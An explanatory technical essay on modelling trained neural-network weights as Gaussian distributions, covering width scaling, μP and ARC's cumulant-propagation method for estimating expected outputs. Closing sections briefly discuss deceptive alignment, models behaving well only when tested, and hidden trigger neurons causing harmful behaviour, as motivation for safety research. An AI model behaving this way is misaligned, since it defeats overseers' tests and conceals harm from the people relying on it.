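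Yang and colleagues derived μP from a spectral condition that also applies to Adam. With Adam, the condition requires the hidden matrix's learning rate to fall as 1/n, so the network of width 640 would have used a sixty-fourth of the rate used at width 10.

Whether lazy theory applies also depends on the learning rate. For standard starting weights and plain SGD, it applies when the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n as the width n grows. In practice, developers often tune one rate for the whole network, and the best value falls more slowly, commonly at about 1/√n. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) investigates why such high rates don't make wide networks unstable, even though theory had predicted they would.

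Haas and colleagues found that in transformers trained with AdamW, updates lined up less with a layer's inputs as training continued, but this alignment hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. This counts against the explanation that a loss of alignment weakens the effect of updates in wide networks. They also analyzed a two-layer linear network and concluded that early instability that later corrects itself is not a sufficient explanation.

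They traced the stability to the loss function. With a learning rate proportional to n^(−a), one SGD step changes the output by an amount of order n^(1−a), which grows without limit as n increases if a is below 1. With a squared-error loss, the error signal grows along with the output and training diverges. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy, which converts the outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct answer. The error signal is then the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, so it stays bounded however large the outputs become.

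Haas and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy loss, the hidden layers remain stable as long as a is at least 1/2. When a equals 1/2, they learn features at a rate that does not depend on width. An ordinary wide classifier therefore does not have to train in the lazy regime, even without μP.

The table compares the rules for an n × n hidden matrix over a fixed number of steps, ignoring constant factors. The last column is an upper limit, because the squared Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the average squared change from a starting matrix to its trained version.

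| Training rule | Change in an entry, relative to its start | Limit on squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, rate 1/n (lazy) | 1/n | 1/n |
| SGD, rate 1/√n, cross-entropy | 1/√n | constant |
| Adam, rate 1/n (μP) | 1/√n | constant |
| Adam, fixed rate | √n | n² |

Hirst and Ramgoolam's networks belong in the bottom row, at least early in training. Lazy theory describes the top row, so these networks' growing distance isn't evidence against it. The growing distance also doesn't show that wide networks move further from their start when the learning rate suits their width.

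### Features that agree across widths

Guth and colleagues found that as their networks got wider, the aligned activations moved closer to those of a very wide network. The last few layers of ResNet-18, the residual network they trained on ImageNet, converged more slowly. They calculated the alignment from training images and measured the remaining differences on test images, so overfitting cannot explain the agreement.

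Guth and colleagues think further widening would help the lagging layers, but they have not tested this. They did not adjust the learning rate, batch size or amount of data to suit the width, and they note that a different choice would probably change the limit.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, made a similar comparison under μP, mostly without repeating training data. Sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, gave similar outputs for individual test examples and represented the data in similar ways. The width they needed depended on the task:

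- about 128 channels for one pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images;
- about 512 channels for four passes through ImageNet;
- about 4,000 units for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of text.

On the harder tasks, agreement weakened as training went on, and narrower networks diverged first. Part of the difference came from random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed that part. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so width also changes what a typical network learns.

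The agreement also depended on μP. Vyas and colleagues found that with standard scaling and one learning rate for all widths, the widest transformers trained with Adam did not learn properly because the rate was too high. This supports the suspicion that some of Hirst and Ramgoolam's widest networks failed. Repeating the data caused further differences, and performance on the training images did not converge even at the greatest widths tested. Hirst and Ramgoolam went through their training data 50 times, so repetition could have affected their comparison too.

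Networks of different widths can have similar distributions without those distributions being Gaussian. Vyas and colleagues measured each neuron's total before the nonlinearity. In the last block of a residual network, these totals were Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, yet their distribution was almost the same at every large width. In a transformer trained on Wikitext-103, the totals stayed close to Gaussian, although their mean and variance changed.

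The Gaussian rainbow model failed on ImageNet at practical widths, and extra width will not help if the limiting distribution is itself non-Gaussian. The evidence for a non-Gaussian limit is indirect, though, because it concerns the neurons' totals and not their weights. In the signal-plus-noise model W₀ + c · uvᵀ, neuron i's total is a Gaussian part plus c · (v·x) · uᵢ. If the entries of u are non-Gaussian, the totals can be too, even though the signal barely changes the histogram of the weights.

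### An experiment that could settle the rest

It is still unclear whether the learned part of the weights becomes more Gaussian as width increases when networks of all widths learn features at the same rate. The following experiment could test this.

1. Train networks of widths from 40 to 2,560 on CIFAR-5m, using each image once. Use Adam with a fixed learning rate in one group and μP in the other, with both groups identical at width 40.
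2. Compare networks at the same training loss, and report failed runs separately.
3. Divide the squared Wasserstein distance by n, so that equal proportional changes give equal values. Rescale the entries to variance 1 before averaging their third and fourth powers, and examine the entries of the leading singular vectors in the same way.
4. Replace the trained weights with Gaussian draws that have the same covariance, aligning one layer at a time as Guth and colleagues did, and measure the loss of accuracy.

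If the fixed learning rate caused the growing departures from Gaussian, the rescaled distance should grow with width only in the first group. If the rescaled fourth power also moves further from the Gaussian value of 3 as width increases in the μP group, wider networks do have less Gaussian weights.

The replacement test would show whether this affects the network's accuracy. If the accuracy gap between trained and resampled networks shrinks towards zero as width grows under μP, a Gaussian with a learned covariance is enough to model wide networks on this task. If the gap levels off while the leading singular vectors settle into a fixed non-Gaussian shape, the model of the weights needs a different distribution, such as a Gaussian mixture, however wide the network is.

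## Predicting a network's behaviour from the distribution of its weights

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, for a wide network with independent Gaussian weights, estimating the average from the weights without running any inputs can take far less computation. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, wants to extend the method to trained networks, and one idea for doing so needs a distribution that describes trained weights.

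### The problem and the cost of sampling

The network has L hidden layers of n ReLU neurons, n inputs, n outputs and no biases. Its weights are independent draws from N(0, 2/n), and its inputs are independent draws from N(0, 1). The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular set of weights. Most theories of wide random networks instead fix the input and average over the weights. The average over weights is zero here, but a particular network's average over inputs generally isn't.

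Sampling N inputs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. Each input takes about n² multiplications per layer.

### Cumulants

Cumulants describe how random variables depend on one another. A first-order cumulant is a mean, and a second-order cumulant is a covariance. Higher orders follow from a rule: the average of a product equals a sum over every way of splitting the variables into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For three variables,

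E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

The third-order cumulant κ(X,Y,Z) is therefore the part of the average of XYZ that can't be calculated from the means and covariances. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. All the means and covariances are zero, but κ(X,Y,Z) is 1. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

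### One layer, step by step

Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn. The second-order version keeps only a list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ.

1. Multiply by the weights. The neurons' totals have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ.
2. Treat each total as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of the neuron's output. For a total with mean zero and standard deviation s, ReLU gives a mean of 0.40s and a variance of 0.34s².
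3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by both neurons' average slopes. ReLU's average slope is 1/2 when the total has mean zero, so the covariance falls to a quarter.
4. Repeat for the next layer, and return the means at the output.

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's total has a variance of about 2, so its average output is about 0.56. Each neuron in the next layer adds up these averages using its own weights. The means of the totals in that layer therefore vary from neuron to neuron, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, which makes the estimate depend on the particular weights.

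Step 3 keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. At width 256, the covariance between two different totals in the first layer is typically about 0.13, so the next term is only about 2% of the first. For a neuron paired with itself, the covariance is its variance, 2, and the first term would miss 27% of the output's variance at any width. Step 2 avoids this error by calculating variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as width grew.

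### Accuracy at equal computation

If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. The second-order version takes about as much computation as running the network on n inputs. With that much computation, sampling would have an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/n² for the second-order version. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinearities, their best version can reach a target error of order 1/n² or smaller with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs.

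The tests used ReLU networks of width 256 and about 17 billion samples to estimate the true averages. At equal computation, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the unoptimised code was often slower than sampling.

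The main weakness of cumulant methods is depth. Their error seems to grow roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, while sampling error does not grow with depth. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest in 2026 to find better methods. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries for networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a forum digest written with the help of a language model, describes an improved cumulant method with 77% less error than the third-order version at 32 layers, though its error was still about eight times that of a carefully designed sampling rule.

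### Where the argument needs independent weights

The method can run on any weights, including trained ones, because step 1 is exact for every matrix. Independence between the weights matters for the terms that the later steps leave out.

With independent weights, the rows of a matrix are nearly perpendicular, so different neurons' totals have covariances of order 1/√n. Each total is also a sum of many weakly dependent terms with random signs, so it is nearly Gaussian, with a third-order cumulant of order 1/n. The omitted terms are therefore small in a wide network.

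If training gives two neurons similar weights, so that their totals have a correlation of 0.8, step 3 estimates the covariance of their outputs as 0.40 when the true value is 0.51. Widening the network does not reduce this error. An exact formula for pairs would fix it, and Wu and colleagues mention other work that uses one. Larger groups of neurons are harder to handle because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 170 million different third-order cumulants and 42 billion fourth-order ones. In a random network, the method can ignore most of these because they are small, but training may make a few large.

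In the coin-toss example, a neuron that fires only when X, Y and Z are all +1 fires a quarter of the time. Three independent coins have the same means and covariances but would make it fire an eighth of the time, so means and covariances alone can't predict how often it fires. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* similarly argues that in trained networks, specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important, and that the algorithm would have to track them.

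### A distribution that makes trained weights look random

The Center proposes giving the algorithm extra information, which it calls advice, and updating this advice at every training step. The advice might be a more structured weight distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. A method that works for typical draws from that distribution should then work for the trained network. The Center compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each update of the advice as the inductive step.

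Such a distribution would also compress the weights. One can describe the distribution and then encode the weights, using short codes for probable values. The better the distribution captures the patterns that training created, the shorter the whole description. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) sketches how to use this. The first step is to find an estimator that works for every network that has no efficient compression. For any other network, the advice supplies the compression, and the estimator works on the compressed version. The hope is that anything that would make the estimator inaccurate is a pattern, and that any pattern allows compression.

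The compression must also be quick to unpack. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce its weights, but running the program would mean retraining the network. The advice might therefore need to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

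The Center has doubts about the idea in this form. If a network began by applying to its weights a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the useful compression might be of the function's output rather than of the weights. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide their structure in the same way, no analysis of the finished network alone could find it, which is a reason to build the advice during training.

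In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, objects that some of what a network learns has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" follows "Barack". Matolcsi sees no clear line between such facts and behaviour that needs an explanation, such as a model acting nicely whenever its developers test it. In a 2026 reply, the Center proposes to learn simple facts about the data separately and to explain all of the network's computation given those facts. The Center expects a network with a trillion weights to need advice with roughly a trillion parameters.

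### Rare failures and deceptive behaviour

Sampling gives little information about events so rare that they are unlikely to appear in any of the samples. Wu and colleagues tested their method on such events by replacing the last ReLU in a random network with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a neuron's total exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%.

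The Center wants such estimates for dangerous behaviour. If a harmful event never occurs in the training samples, SGD does not train the network to avoid it. Gradient descent on a calculated estimate of the loss could take the event into account before it happened. A special concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would act differently given the chance. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) points out that even a huge number of test inputs may not expose this, since a highly intelligent system may recognise that they are traps.

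Predictions of rare events are also the most affected by assuming the wrong distribution. For example, a neuron's total would exceed five standard deviations hundreds of times as often if it had logistic tails as it would if it were Gaussian. The good results for random networks may therefore not carry over to trained ones.

### Progress on trained networks

*Competing with sampling* reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Low-order cumulants are not enough even for these networks. The proposed method represents the network as a polynomial, takes the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and sums a series built from them. Brute force can compute the sum if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but the Center was still looking for a faster method for less extreme cases.

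Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, by gradient descent on the calculated loss. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary SGD, possibly because the method loses accuracy as the student's weights become less random.

According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it as advice. The contest announcement describes good estimates as hard to produce for trained networks, even tiny ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding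 the phenomenon below 50%.

### What the two Gaussian models could supply

The rainbow model and the 13-parameter Gaussian model both describe trained weights as random draws, so either might seem to provide the distribution the Center needs. The comparison below is an inference from the published results, and neither the Center nor the developers of either model have made it.

| What the proposal needs | Rainbow model with Gaussian weights | 13-parameter model |
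|---|---|---|
| A description of one particular network | Yes | No, it describes one matrix over many training runs |
| Dependence between layers | A rotation | None |
| Advice no larger than the network | About n²/2 numbers for an n × n layer | 13 numbers |
| Advice that training can update | Possible in principle | Needs many parallel runs |
| Fresh draws that behave like the trained network | Nearly, for some image classifiers | Unlikely |

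The last row matters most. If the trained weights were a typical draw, other draws would perform about equally well. Guth and colleagues' resampled scattering networks kept most but not all of the original's accuracy, so the original is still an unusually good draw. The 13-parameter model does much worse by this standard. It treats each matrix independently of the layers around it, so a network with redrawn hidden matrices would probably classify digits at close to chance. Matching the averages of a few dozen polynomials in the weights does not make a trained matrix typical in the sense the Center needs.

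Even a perfect covariance model would still need a suitable estimator. Suppose a layer's learned covariance spreads the signal evenly over 30 directions. The totals of two independently drawn neurons then have a typical correlation of about 1/√30, or 0.18, however wide the layer is, compared with 0.06 in a random network of width 256. As a result, the first term that step 3 omits rises from 2% to about 6% of the term it retains, and extra width no longer shrinks it. Cumulant propagation might still work if the number of directions were large, but its error would depend on that number rather than on the width.

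Wu and colleagues list dependent or non-Gaussian weights as an open problem. *Competing with sampling* reports a similar gap in a simpler task, estimating the probability that a random input activates every neuron in a single layer. The Center had a method for independent Gaussian weights and believed it could handle one simple kind of covariance, but had no general solution.

Predicting rare behaviour can require a more detailed description of the weights than predicting average accuracy. Suppose a few neurons in a wide layer detect an unusual trigger and switch the network to harmful behaviour. These neurons would barely change the layer's covariance, so a network resampled from that covariance would almost certainly lose its response to the trigger while keeping most of its accuracy. To predict the harmful behaviour, the description would have to represent those neurons separately, for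 example as their own component of a Gaussian mixture.
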